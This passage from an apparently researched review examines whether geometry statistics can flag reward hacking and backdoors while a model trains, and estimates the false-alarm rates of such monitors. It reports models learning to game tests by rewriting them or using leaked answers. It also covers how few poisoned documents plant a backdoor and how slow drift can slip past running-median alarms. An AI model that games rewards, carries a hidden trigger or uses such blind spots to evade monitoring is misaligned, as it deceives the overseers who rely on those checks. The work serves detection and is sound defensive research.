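Representations therefore contained some information about cheating that was hard to see in the text, though less than the gradients did. Surprisingly, the linear classifier did worse than clustering without labels, even though it learned from labelled examples and a linear direction had worked very well for Wu and Tang. This may be because the maths responses, unlike the rewritten tests, did not openly describe a shortcut. Or the classifier may have been badly trained, so its result is only weak evidence against directed measurements.

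Both kinds of clustering failed at step 20, when about 92% of responses were cheating. Wang and colleagues explain that the clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size, so it splits the cheating responses between them. They argue that detection matters less by then, because a developer would want to step in earlier. This is reasonable for a developer who has been checking from the start, but one who first checks at step 20 could wrongly conclude from the clusters that much of the output is honest.

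The number of clusters can also change. On the logic task, the fingerprints formed roughly two clusters at step 10 but three at step 25, and the F1 score fell from 0.83 at step 5 to 0.77. The shape of a new cluster doesn't show whether it contains cheating, guessing or a better way of solving the problem, so a new cluster is not by itself a reliable alarm for reward hacking.

The F1 scores are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify which class counts as positive. In a sample of 258 logic responses from step 5, 226 were cheating. If cheating is the positive class, labelling every response as cheating would give an F1 of 0.93, better than the method's 0.83. But 0.83 would be impressive if honest is the positive class, since labelling every response as honest would give only 0.22.

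As an alarm, the method depends heavily on the expert. The algorithm always returns two clusters, even if no response is cheating, so it can't show by itself that any cheating occurred. At one checkpoint in the programming task, GPT-5.3 labeled all the inspected examples from the "honest" cluster honest, but only about 55% of that cluster was honest by the hint-swapping test. The expert consistently identified the more honest of the two clusters, which is enough to sort responses once cheating is known to exist, but not to establish whether it exists. Wang and colleagues tested detection on models that were learning to cheat, so the results give no false alarm rate for runs without cheating.

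The fingerprints are also slow to compute. Wang and colleagues report 2.82 minutes with five layers, 10.2 minutes with all layers and 120 minutes with the full set of weights. They give these as times per response, so even the five-layer version would take about 12 hours for 258 responses. But they also say the full version takes around 10 minutes, which contradicts the 120, so the units may be wrong. Either way, gradients take much more computation than representations, as Billa also found.

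The method helps repair a model. Wang and colleagues stopped the maths run at step 10, used the fingerprints to select honest responses, and trained the model further on those. By the hint-swapping test, 88% of the selected responses were honest. The model's true accuracy reached 37.1%, compared with 32.0% after training on a random selection of correct answers and 5.7% when reinforcement learning continued. A model trained without leaked answers reached 48.4%.

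### Successful training moves representations too

A geometry alarm for reward hacking has to distinguish cheating from improvement. Effective rank may not distinguish them, because it fell during ordinary reinforcement learning in the Tülu models and could also fall when a model repeats one trick.

Distance from earlier responses has the same problem. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a response is, not whether it is worse, so a much better answer can also be an outlier. Small changes add up across many dimensions. If reinforcement learning made the responses 15% more spread out in each of 128 directions, about half of them would exceed the cutoff that only 1% of earlier responses exceeded.

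Compression can cause the opposite error. If a model learned to give everyone nearly the same bland answer, close to the old average, the outlier share would fall to zero. Miao and colleagues found that normal responses stayed close to the earlier ones in their compressed space, so neither problem is inevitable. But they trained chatbots to give answers that people prefer, and a model that learns to solve problems it previously couldn't may change much more.

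The shortcut score is the most promising of these measurements because it stayed flat during reinforcement learning when the models had no access to the tests. However, those runs also earned much less reward than the cheating runs because the models could solve few of the problems. Phi-4-mini, for example, ended up with 15.2% of its LeetCode solutions correct. The score might therefore partly reflect how much training had changed the model.

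A fairer control would be a run in which the model could cheat but earned just as much reward honestly. Wu and Tang nearly produced one. When they mixed easy problems with medium ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly even though it could still rewrite the tests, while Llama returned to cheating. Comparing several such honest runs with cheating runs of the same model, at equal reward, would show whether effective rank, the outlier share or the shortcut score responds to cheating itself.

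## Can geometry reveal a backdoor being trained in?

Developers can often use representation geometry to identify the individual training examples that carry a backdoor, as long as they run those examples through the model. An alarm that tracks one geometry statistic per checkpoint is much less reliable. A working backdoor needs so little poisoned data that the overall shape of the representations may hardly change, and a statistic computed on a probe set without the trigger may not change at all.

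### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced the best-known method for finding poisoned examples. Tran, Li and Mądry took images from one class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They added a small mark to each image as the trigger and labelled it as another class, so that a marked airplane might be labelled a bird. After they added 250 of these images to the 5,000 real ones in the second class, the networks misclassified 74% to 99.8% of new images with the mark, depending on the attack. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

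A marked airplane still looks like an airplane, so the network must rely on the mark to label it "bird". Training therefore amplifies the mark's effect on the representations. Among the images labelled "bird", the poisoned ones become a small group whose average representation differs from that of the real birds. When Tran and colleagues tried their method on the raw images rather than the representations, the signal was too weak to detect.

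If ε is the poisoned share of the class and Δ is the difference between the two averages, the covariance matrix of the class is

C = (1 − ε)C_clean + εC_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term is extra variance along the line between the two averages. If it is large enough, this line lies close to the direction in which the class varies most, which is the top singular vector of the centred representations. The method uses that direction to score each example:

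1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, collect the representations from a late layer and subtract their average.
3. Find the top singular vector, v.
4. Score each example by ((representation − class average) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples from every class. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the developer thinks a class could contain.
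6. Train a new network on what is left.

In one experiment, adding the poisoned airplanes to the bird class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 attacks in the paper's main results. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the network retrained on the remaining data misclassified only 2.0% of marked images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

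Tran and colleagues also prove that the method separates the two groups if the squared length of Δ is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. The distance between the averages needed for this guarantee grows as the poison gets rarer, from about 8σ when 10% of the class is poisoned to about 24σ when 1% is. The method can also work at smaller distances, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

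This procedure cleans a dataset but does not raise an alarm, since it removes the same number of examples from every class whether or not anyone has tampered with the data. A developer who allowed for 250 poisoned images per class would discard 3,750 images in total, and at least 3,500 of them would be clean if the attacker had targeted one class. Many false positives are acceptable in a filter, since the new networks were about as accurate as one trained on clean data, but they are not acceptable in an alarm that stops a training run.

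### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, another method from 2018, splits the representations in each class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspect. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested it alongside spectral signatures, with five training runs for each setting and unpoisoned runs as controls. The clustering algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so Tamang flagged the smaller one only if it held at most 35% of the class.

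On CIFAR-10, both methods did well when poison was scarce and failed when it was plentiful:

| Poisoned share of all training images | Poisoned share of the target class | Attack success | Poisoned images that clustering found | AUROC of spectral scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.93 |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.55 |

Tamang suggests that clustering failed at 10% because each cluster then held about half the class, which exceeds the 35% limit. The paper doesn't explain why the spectral scores failed, but it may be because the poisoned and clean groups were about equally far from the class average. That average lies between the two groups, at a distance of (1 − ε) × |Δ| from the poisoned average and ε × |Δ| from the clean one. These distances are equal when half the class is poisoned, so the squared scores don't separate the groups.

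Tamang also tested chest X-rays, where the target class was larger before poisoning. When 10% of the training set was poisoned, the poisoned images made up only 28% of that class, and clustering found 99.5% of them.

The unpoisoned runs are the most useful part of the study for judging alarms. Clustering flagged nothing in the five clean X-ray runs, but it flagged about 1,500 and 1,700 images in two of the five clean CIFAR-10 runs. On CIFAR-10, a developer who treated any flagged cluster as an alarm would have had those two false alarms and no alarm in the five most heavily poisoned runs.

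### Settings for code models

Spectral signatures need different settings for language models than for image classifiers. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested the method on CodeBERT and CodeT5, which they trained to summarise Python functions. Every poisoned example had a trigger in its code and the same false summary, which said the function loads safely from disk.

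The study covers nine attacks, which combine three kinds of trigger with three poisoning rates (1%, 5% and 10% of the data). The trigger was a fixed piece of unused code, a randomly generated one, or a change adapted to each function. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. Le and colleagues tried 28 versions of the method against each attack, or 252 combinations in total. The versions differed in how many singular vectors the score used (from 1 to 50), which model supplied the representations, and whether they removed 10% or 15% of the data.

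The usual settings for code models, which use ten singular vectors, often failed. When 5% of the data contained randomly generated triggers, the attack still succeeded every time after the defence. The best version of the defence cut the success rate to 4.3%. Le and colleagues say the usual settings were not the best for six of the nine attacks, but their results show that other settings gave a lower attack success rate for only five.

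The best number of singular vectors depended on how rare the poison was. With 1% of the data poisoned, attacks succeeded 98% of the time on average when the score used one to three vectors, but 11% of the time when it used ten or more. At 5% and 10%, fewer vectors did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error. Based on the covariance formula, the likely reason is that the poison adds little variance when ε is small, so its direction ranks below many ordinary differences between functions.

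Removing most of the poison isn't always enough. The share of poisoned examples that the method removed had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with its success in stopping the attack. Le and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a newer model, with 1% of the data poisoned. More than 99.9% of the examples left after filtering were clean, yet the fixed trigger still worked every time, and the randomly generated one worked half the time even with improved settings. (The round percentages in these results may mean that there were few test cases.)

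The improved settings are also hard to find in practice. Le and colleagues found the best ones by retraining the model and testing it with the real trigger, which a developer facing an unknown attack doesn't have.

### From individual examples to one number

An alarm that tracks one number per checkpoint would start from the same covariance matrix but discard the scores of individual examples. Suppose clean representations vary equally in 100 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the trigger shifts a representation by 5 standard deviations in one direction. If 1% of the inputs are poisoned, the last term of the formula adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 25, or about 0.25, to the variance in that direction. The participation ratio is then

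(99 + 1.25)² / (99 + 1.25²) = 99.94

The poison lowers the effective rank, computed from eigenvalues, from 100 to 99.97. These figures and the ones below are calculations for an invented model, not experimental results.

| Share of inputs poisoned | Participation ratio | Distance of poisoned average from overall average | Distance of clean average from overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.99999 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
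| 1% | 99.94 | 4.95 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 95.4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 74.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

When few inputs are poisoned, the participation ratio barely changes, but the poisoned examples lie far from the overall average in the direction of the shift. If 1% are poisoned, a cut-off 3 standard deviations from the average in that direction would catch 97% of the poisoned examples and about 0.1% of the clean ones. When half the inputs are poisoned, the participation ratio changes a great deal, but distance from the average no longer separates poisoned from clean examples, which fits Tamang's result. An attacker who wants to stay hidden will poison only a few inputs. A fall of 0.06 in the participation ratio would be impossible to notice in a run where dimension counts can double or triple for ordinary reasons.

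Scoring individual examples is limited by how well the developer can find the right direction from the data. In this example, standard results on random covariance matrices imply that the top singular vector of 10,000 examples would lie about 26 degrees from the true direction, close enough to be useful. With 1,000 examples, only ten of them poisoned, sampling noise would probably hide that direction. Real representations also vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the right one harder to find.

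The ε in the formula is the poisoned share of the probe set (the inputs the developer measures), not of the training data. If no probe input contains the trigger, ε and the whole term are zero, however well the model has learned the backdoor. The poison could still change how the model represents ordinary inputs, but the formula doesn't give the size or direction of that change.

The closest experiment to a running alarm is in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They trained image classifiers on poisoned data and, during training, repeatedly estimated how much information the last hidden layer contained about the input image, separately for each class. Like a spectral statistic, this estimate reduces many representations to one number.

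When 10% of the images in each class carried a visible patch and the label of the target class, the statistic was higher for the target class than for the clean classes. When the trigger was a faint pattern blended over the whole image, the statistic fell almost to zero for the poisoned images, but its value for the target class as a whole ended up similar to that of the clean classes. The poisoned images had formed their own compact cluster early in training, but the class-wide statistic did not reveal it.

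When less of the data was poisoned, the class-wide statistic ended up nearly the same for the target class and the clean classes in all four attacks that Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared. Three of those attacks poisoned 1% of the data, and the fourth poisoned 10% of the target class. The statistic might still have differed briefly during training, but a developer would have needed clean classes to compare against, and ordinary language-model pretraining has no such classes.

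### How little poison a backdoor needs

The calculation with 1% poison is generous, because language models can learn a backdoor from far less. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models and found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough. They made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and about a twentieth of that share for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoors also started working at similar stages of training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

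They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. As they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A larger training set therefore makes the poisoned fraction ε smaller without making the backdoor much weaker.

At these levels, even a probe set drawn at random from the training data would be unlikely to contain the trigger. If poisoned documents make up about the same share of documents as of tokens, 10,000 random inputs from the 13-billion-parameter model's data would have about a 1 in 60 chance of including at least one. The guarantee that Tran and colleagues proved would hold only if the two averages were almost 2,000 standard deviations apart.

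The developer could instead score every training document. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training data would contain about 155 million documents. Discarding the most unusual 0.1% would remove about 155,000, which would probably be an acceptable loss. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the 250 poisoned documents would be among them. Scoring all the data with the finished model would also take roughly a third as much computation as training. Reusing the representations computed during training would avoid this extra computation, but the model would have changed between one document and the next.

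The best evidence that geometry can find very rare poison comes from models that match images with captions. An attack on these models can work with only 0.01% of the training data poisoned. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that the poisoned examples had unusually sparse surroundings in the representation space. One of their scores compares an example's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour with the same distance for each of those neighbours:

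score = average of (example's distance / neighbour's distance)

A score well above 1 means the example is more isolated than its neighbours. The score depends on an example's immediate surroundings, not on whether the poison contributes much to the overall variance. Huang and colleagues report high accuracy with such methods and say they can clean a dataset of millions of images in 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors. They also found an accidental backdoor in CC3M, a widely used web dataset, and in a popular open model trained on it. Nobody had told them what to look for, and developers hope to use geometry to make this kind of discovery.

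It is not yet clear how well this would work for text. *GradSentry* (2026) argues that many existing filters compare examples with each other, so they depend on the amount of data and how densely it fills the space, especially when poisoned examples are heavily outnumbered. Its alternative computes the spectral entropy of each example's gradient and removes examples with unusually high values. Spectral entropy is the same type of statistic as effective rank, but this method produces one value per example instead of one for the whole checkpoint.

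### Looking for the trigger in a language model's activations

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that an activation-based method can fail when triggers are rare. Zhong and Raghunathan studied a language model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. They collected its activations on 313 harmful prompts, 313 similar harmless prompts, and a varying number of triggered prompts, then found the two main directions of variation. These directions clearly separated the triggered prompts from the rest when there were 313 of them, but not when there were ten.

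Zhong and Raghunathan also cite AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations. On it, the F1 score of a method based on the main directions of variation fell from 0.695 to 0.038 when the share of positive examples fell from half to 1%. In both cases the method was barely better than labelling every example as positive, which would score 0.667 and 0.020, so the drop is less informative than it looks.

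Their own method subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned one and finds the main directions of the difference, which needs no data. It then records how strongly ordinary conversations activate each direction, and flags any input outside the range seen so far. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93% of responses to triggered prompts and less than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth it flagged 67% of responses to triggered prompts, which they attribute to trigger words that also occur in ordinary conversations.

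A simpler measure, tested for comparison, was how far the fine-tuned model's activations had moved from the original model's on each prompt. At a false positive rate of 2%, it detected 97% of triggered prompts in one model but only 12% in another poisoned in the same way. The size of the change is therefore not a dependable sign of a backdoor.

Both measures can flag a triggered prompt only when the model receives one. An auditor may never come across such a prompt, but a developer has the training data, where the poisoned examples contain the trigger. The developer could run the monitor on new training batches, using an earlier checkpoint as the original model. Zhong and Raghunathan didn't test this, and a model might learn from the poison so gradually that the range of normal values widens as it learns.

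### Comparing a model with a clean version of itself

Another approach looks for inputs that are close to the trigger but need not match it exactly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The method then runs both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and ranks the groups by how much the models' activations differ.

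In one test by Haselhorst and colleagues, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. A group of prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, so a developer reading the highest-scoring prompts would have had a strong hint. When the researchers supplied the real triggers, these scored at least 7 in all eight of their backdoored models, which had seven to nine billion parameters.

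They also measured the score while a backdoor was forming, one of the few results on timing in a language model. The group of related prompts entered the top 5% within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor was still misfiring on many inputs. This is encouraging, but the score can't yet serve as an alarm, because about 26 of the 518 groups are in the top 5% for any model, even a clean one, and only someone who already knows the trigger can tell which of them matters. A developer would also have to train a new copy for every checkpoint.

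The method is less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string. A random password has no related topics, so Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect ordinary prompts to reveal it. Testing the model's behaviour may be more practical. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for auditors without access to the training data, ranks candidate strings by how often they set off the bad behaviour. This can only find a trigger that is among the candidates, but it recovered the planted one wherever the backdoor worked, while three gradient-based searches never did.

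In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compare weights, activations and outputs directly. They planted five kinds of backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B and translated each difference between the original and fine-tuned models into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, a good method should put "whale" near the top.

The best weight-based method ranked a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. For backdoors that nobody had tried to conceal, a simple comparison of output probabilities on ordinary text did as well as any other method, so the activations offered no clear advantage there. The activation and output methods both rely on the backdoor leaving a trace on ordinary text, and an attacker can train the model to leave none. Petrowitsch and colleagues also had to know the right word to score the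 rankings, so the rankings are not detection rates.

Their controls are a good example of how to test a backdoor alarm. For each backdoor, they trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One weight-based method designed to find the trigger often ranked it first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as highly in the control models, which had no backdoor. The method had found a string that the model had learned to recognise, and a developer would still have to put that string in a prompt to find out whether it did any harm.

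## How many false alarms would a real training run produce?

At the error rates measured so far, most alarms would be false when the event they are meant to detect is rare. A developer who monitors many layers and checkpoints could get more than a hundred false alarms in a single run.

### What share of alarms would be real?

The most complete grokking test, by Wang and colleagues, gave a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 50%. The predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are real, also depends on the base rate:

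predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

In that test, 5 of 17 runs grokked. Four of the ten alarms were real, so the predictive value was 40%.

If only one run in 100 contains the event, then among 1,000 runs the alarm would fire in 8 of the 10 with the event and in 495 of the 990 without it. Only 8 of the 503 alarms, about 1.6%, would be real. An alarm would therefore raise the developer's estimate of the chance that a run contains the event from 1% to 1.6%, and the absence of an alarm would lower it to 0.4%.

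Better sensitivity would hardly help. Catching every event would raise the predictive value to only 2.0%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 3.1%. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.8%. Establishing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 370 event-free runs with no false alarms.

Computer security has the same problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which are left by intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore such a detector, even if they had time to check every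 alarm.

The base rate differs between the three kinds of event. When Khalifa and colleagues put eight models straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. At that rate, about 35% of alarms would be real. Backdoors are presumably much rarer. New capabilities appear in almost every run, so the developer would have to measure their base rate per stretch of training instead of per run.

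The 50% figure is also very uncertain. It comes from six false alarms in 12 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 79%. With a base rate of one in 100, the predictive value would be 3.7% at the low end of that interval and 1.0% at the high end. A predictive value of 1.0% equals the base rate, so the alarm would carry no information. Measuring the false alarm rate to within five percentage points would take about 380 runs.

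### Looking 64,000 times

So far, each run has had one alarm based on one statistic. A developer who tracks 4 statistics in 32 layers at 500 checkpoints makes 64,000 comparisons. Suppose the alarm fires whenever a statistic is more than three standard deviations from its average. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, this happens by chance 0.27% of the time, or once every 370 readings on average. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives this calculation for industrial control charts. The developer would get about 173 false alarms, and 29% of checkpoints would have at least one.

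To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole run below 5%, the developer would need a stricter threshold of about 4.9 standard deviations. But a real shift of four standard deviations would then set off the alarm at a given checkpoint only 17% of the time, compared with 84% under the looser threshold.

Averaging each statistic over all the layers would leave 2,000 comparisons and about five false alarms. But if only one layer shifted by four standard deviations, the average of 32 independent layers would move by 0.7 of its own standard deviation. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) describes a trial run of a model that divides its work among sub-networks called experts. The division became very uneven in two layers, but the average over all layers stayed in its usual range.

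### Why real training breaks the calculation

Real statistics are neither steady nor independent. If one drifts by 0.01 standard deviations per checkpoint, it is five standard deviations from its starting level after 500 checkpoints. By then, an alarm with a fixed threshold of three standard deviations would fire at almost every checkpoint. Effective rank moves much further than that during the normal phases of pretraining.

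Readings from neighbouring checkpoints are also correlated. If the correlation is 0.9, the expected number of extreme readings is still 173, but they come in clusters. The figure of 173 also assumes that the developer knows the statistic's true average and spread. With this much correlation, an estimate of the average from 50 checkpoints is no more accurate than one from three independent readings. Most of the four statistics are computed from the same spectrum, so one harmless change can set off several alarms at once.

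Extreme values are also much more common than a normal distribution predicts. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers the training of a family of open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. It scores each step's loss by how far it lies above the recent median, in units comparable to standard deviations. Normally distributed noise would exceed a score of 5 about 0.06 times in the 210,000 steps of the largest model's first phase. On the training path that led to the final model, the score rose above 5 in 83 separate episodes, with a median peak of about 17. These were real jumps in the loss, but half lasted four steps or fewer, and at least one passed without affecting training.

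### Baselines from other runs

The best way to account for a statistic's normal trend is to compare the run with a healthy one at the same step. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, made this comparison for an eight-billion-parameter model with rounding errors deliberately added to its attention calculation. They tracked the stable rank of the model's recent weight updates. Stable rank is a count of dimensions that depends heavily on the largest singular value. By step 15,000, it was 51% of its value in the healthy run, while the loss was still falling. The loss began to rise near step 19,000.

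Huang and colleagues point out that healthy updates can also have low rank, so a low rank means little without a matched healthy run for comparison. But one healthy run isn't enough to estimate a false alarm rate, and a matched run of a commercial model would roughly double the cost of training.

Smaller runs are cheaper, and they can show what a larger run's loss curve should look like. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided each model's loss curve by its final value. The curves for different model sizes lined up when the runs matched in learning rate schedule, amount of text per parameter and how long the optimiser averages over past updates. When they trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters, a departure from the shared curve revealed a numerical fault well before the loss itself rose. Effective rank may not line up as neatly across sizes. In Billa's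 small models, the lowest RankMe on sorting and multiplication rose with model size.

Comparing two runs also reduces sensitivity, because both are noisy. If their noise is independent and equally large, the difference between them has a standard deviation 1.4 times that of one run, so a shift of four standard deviations in one run is only 2.8 standard deviations of the difference. *PolyPythias* (2025) would be a good source for measuring normal variation, because it provides ten runs with different random seeds at each of five model sizes.

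An alarm that fits its baseline runs too closely can fail when the settings change. One of Howe's grokking alarms gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning with few false alarms, but it lost that lead time when Howe changed the training method. A simpler alarm kept working but was more prone to false alarms.

### Removing the trend

Without a matched run, a developer can compare each reading with the run's own recent past. The *K2-Horizon* score subtracts the median reading over the last 1% of training from the current reading, then divides by the typical distance from that median. This baseline follows the trend, and a few extreme readings barely affect it.

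Subtracting a running median can hide a slow change, because the change becomes part of the baseline. Suppose effective rank falls by one standard deviation every 1,000 steps, and the developer subtracts the median of the last 2,000 steps. That median lags about 1,000 steps behind, so the trend never puts effective rank more than about one standard deviation below it. After 20,000 steps, effective rank has fallen by 20 standard deviations without setting off the alarm. A model that gradually learned to cheat could escape notice this way.

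### Waiting for a sustained change

Another remedy is to ignore brief jumps. The monitor in *K2-Horizon* restarts training only if the loss stays above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeds 1.2 at least once. A looser five-step rule only triggers a notification.

If noise is independent between checkpoints, requiring two consecutive readings beyond three standard deviations in the same direction cuts the expected number of false alarms in 64,000 comparisons from 173 to 0.2. But if neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9, nearly 80 such pairs would still occur by chance. The rule also delays alarms by at least one checkpoint and misses real changes that come and go between measurements. In the grokking test by Wang and colleagues, a rule that required a sustained signal above a higher threshold produced fewer false alarms but was also somewhat less sensitive.

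### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is better suited to small, lasting changes. To detect a fall, the developer measures how far each reading lies below the baseline in standard deviations, z. The developer then subtracts a small allowance, k, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + z − k)

The alarm fires when the total exceeds a threshold, h. Suppose a model's effective rank has averaged 200 with a standard deviation of 4, and the developer sets k = 0.5 and h = 5.

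| Checkpoint | Effective rank | z | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 196 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 194 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 197 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 192 | 2.0 | 3.25 |
| 6 | 195 | 1.25 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 192 | 2.0 | 5.5 (alarm) |

No single reading is more than two standard deviations from the average, so a three-standard-deviation rule would not have fired.

The usual way to choose k and h is by the average run length, which the software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before the alarm fires. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real shift. The statistics software JMP comes with the same settings as this example, and its makers compare them with the three-standard-deviation rule:

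| Shift, in standard deviations | Average run length, three-standard-deviation rule | Average run length, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

A CUSUM chart detects small shifts about four times sooner, but large ones slightly later. It doesn't solve the problem of many comparisons. Monitoring 4 statistics in each of 32 layers requires 128 charts, which would produce about 138 false alarms over 500 checkpoints. Raising the alarm threshold, h, to about 10 would reduce this to roughly one, according to a standard approximation, but would double the average delay after a one-standard-deviation shift to about 20 checkpoints. Truong and colleagues measured their grokking runs every 200 steps, so 20 checkpoints would be 4,000 steps, about four times the average lead they reported.

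These run lengths also assume that readings are independent. If the statistic in a healthy run drifts to 1.5 standard deviations below its average and stays there for six checkpoints, the total passes 5.

### A test that combined these remedies

In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) tested CUSUM charts with matched baselines. Wang trained Qwen3-0.6B on instruction data for 300 steps, then continued training from that checkpoint in four separate branches. The first continued unchanged, the second used a learning rate 15 times higher, the third repeated the same eight examples, and the fourth switched to maths problems with a learning rate eight times higher. Each branch ran for 600 steps, with measurements every ten steps, and Wang repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

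The alarm monitored five statistics, including RankMe and effective rank, for both rises and falls. For each seed, Wang set the thresholds using only the healthy branches of the other two seeds. The alarm detected all three kinds of damage with every seed, 10 to 60 steps after the branches split. But it also fired on all three healthy branches, at steps 60, 450 and 460, despite thresholds of 12 to 20 standard deviations.

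The false alarms happened mainly because healthy runs had slightly different average levels. One seed had a RankMe of 814.2, while the others had 812.9 and 813.1, and the standard deviation was only 0.5. A constant gap of about 2.4 standard deviations adds 1.9 to the running total at every measurement, so the total passes even a threshold of 12 at the seventh measurement. Measuring each branch's change from its own starting point stopped the false alarm on one healthy branch, but the other two still set off the alarm, at steps 140 and 240.

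Three runs can't establish a false alarm rate, but two calibration runs are clearly too few to set thresholds for ten separate tests. Wang simulated 12 independent statistics and chose thresholds that gave no false alarms on two calibration series. On new data, the combined alarm fired falsely 98.5% of the time.

Using fewer tests would have reduced sensitivity. An alarm based only on falling RankMe fired on just one healthy branch, but it completely missed the damage from repeated examples because RankMe rose in that case.

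An ordinary alarm on held-out loss did better, detecting every kind of damage within 30 steps with no false alarms. The geometry alarm was faster in only one of nine comparisons, by ten steps. Whether RankMe rose or fell helped distinguish the repeated examples from the other two problems, so geometry may be more useful for diagnosing damage than for detecting it.

Whether an alarm counts as false can depend on what the developer wants. In the maths branch, the model's loss on new maths problems improved from 1.40 to 1.10, while its loss on the original instruction data worsened from 2.58 to 2.98. A developer who wanted only the maths skill might have called the alarm false.

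### Logging planned changes

Some false alarms are predictable because the developer causes the change that triggers them. In *K2-Horizon*, the largest model's second phase began with a new data mixture, a reset optimiser and a learning rate that climbed back to its peak over 1,000 steps. The average loss jumped from 0.88 to 1.10 and was still 0.98 at the end of training. A loss threshold of 0.97 that suited the first phase would have been useless in the second.

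In *OPEN-1B* (2026), a training run with public records, the training loss rose from 2.56 to 2.66 between 150 billion and 250 billion tokens because the mix of data was changing. The loss on a fixed held-out set improved from 2.65 to 2.61.

With a log of planned changes, the developer can pause the alarm after each change and collect a new baseline. The pause is risky because a new dataset may contain poisoned examples and a new reward may have a loophole. Running targeted evaluations during the pause is safer.

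### Responding to an alarm

The response to an alarm should depend on how likely the alarm is to be correct and how much time and compute the response would take. Saving a checkpoint takes little enough to do after every alarm, but discarding thousands of training steps would waste too much work to do each time. This favours two thresholds, a low one that prompts an investigation and a high one that stops the run.

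A sensible response would go roughly as follows:

1. Save the current checkpoint, and keep the last one from before the statistic moved.
2. Check the log for planned changes, and repeat the measurement on a second probe set.
3. Run evaluations aimed at the suspected event. For reward hacking, that means reading high-scoring answers and checking whether they really solve the task. For a backdoor, it means looking for outliers among recent training examples.
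4. Compare the statistic with a matched run at the same step. If there isn't one, replay the stretch from the earlier checkpoint.

Replaying training from a checkpoint can show whether a problem is repeatable. Near step 199,555, the loss of the largest K2-Horizon model jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The team resumed from step 199,500 ten times, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 failed at nearly the same place. The run got past that point after the team went back to step 196,000. The team deliberately set no limit on how many times the monitor can restart from the same checkpoint, because engineers can use repeated failures to identify which checkpoint to examine.

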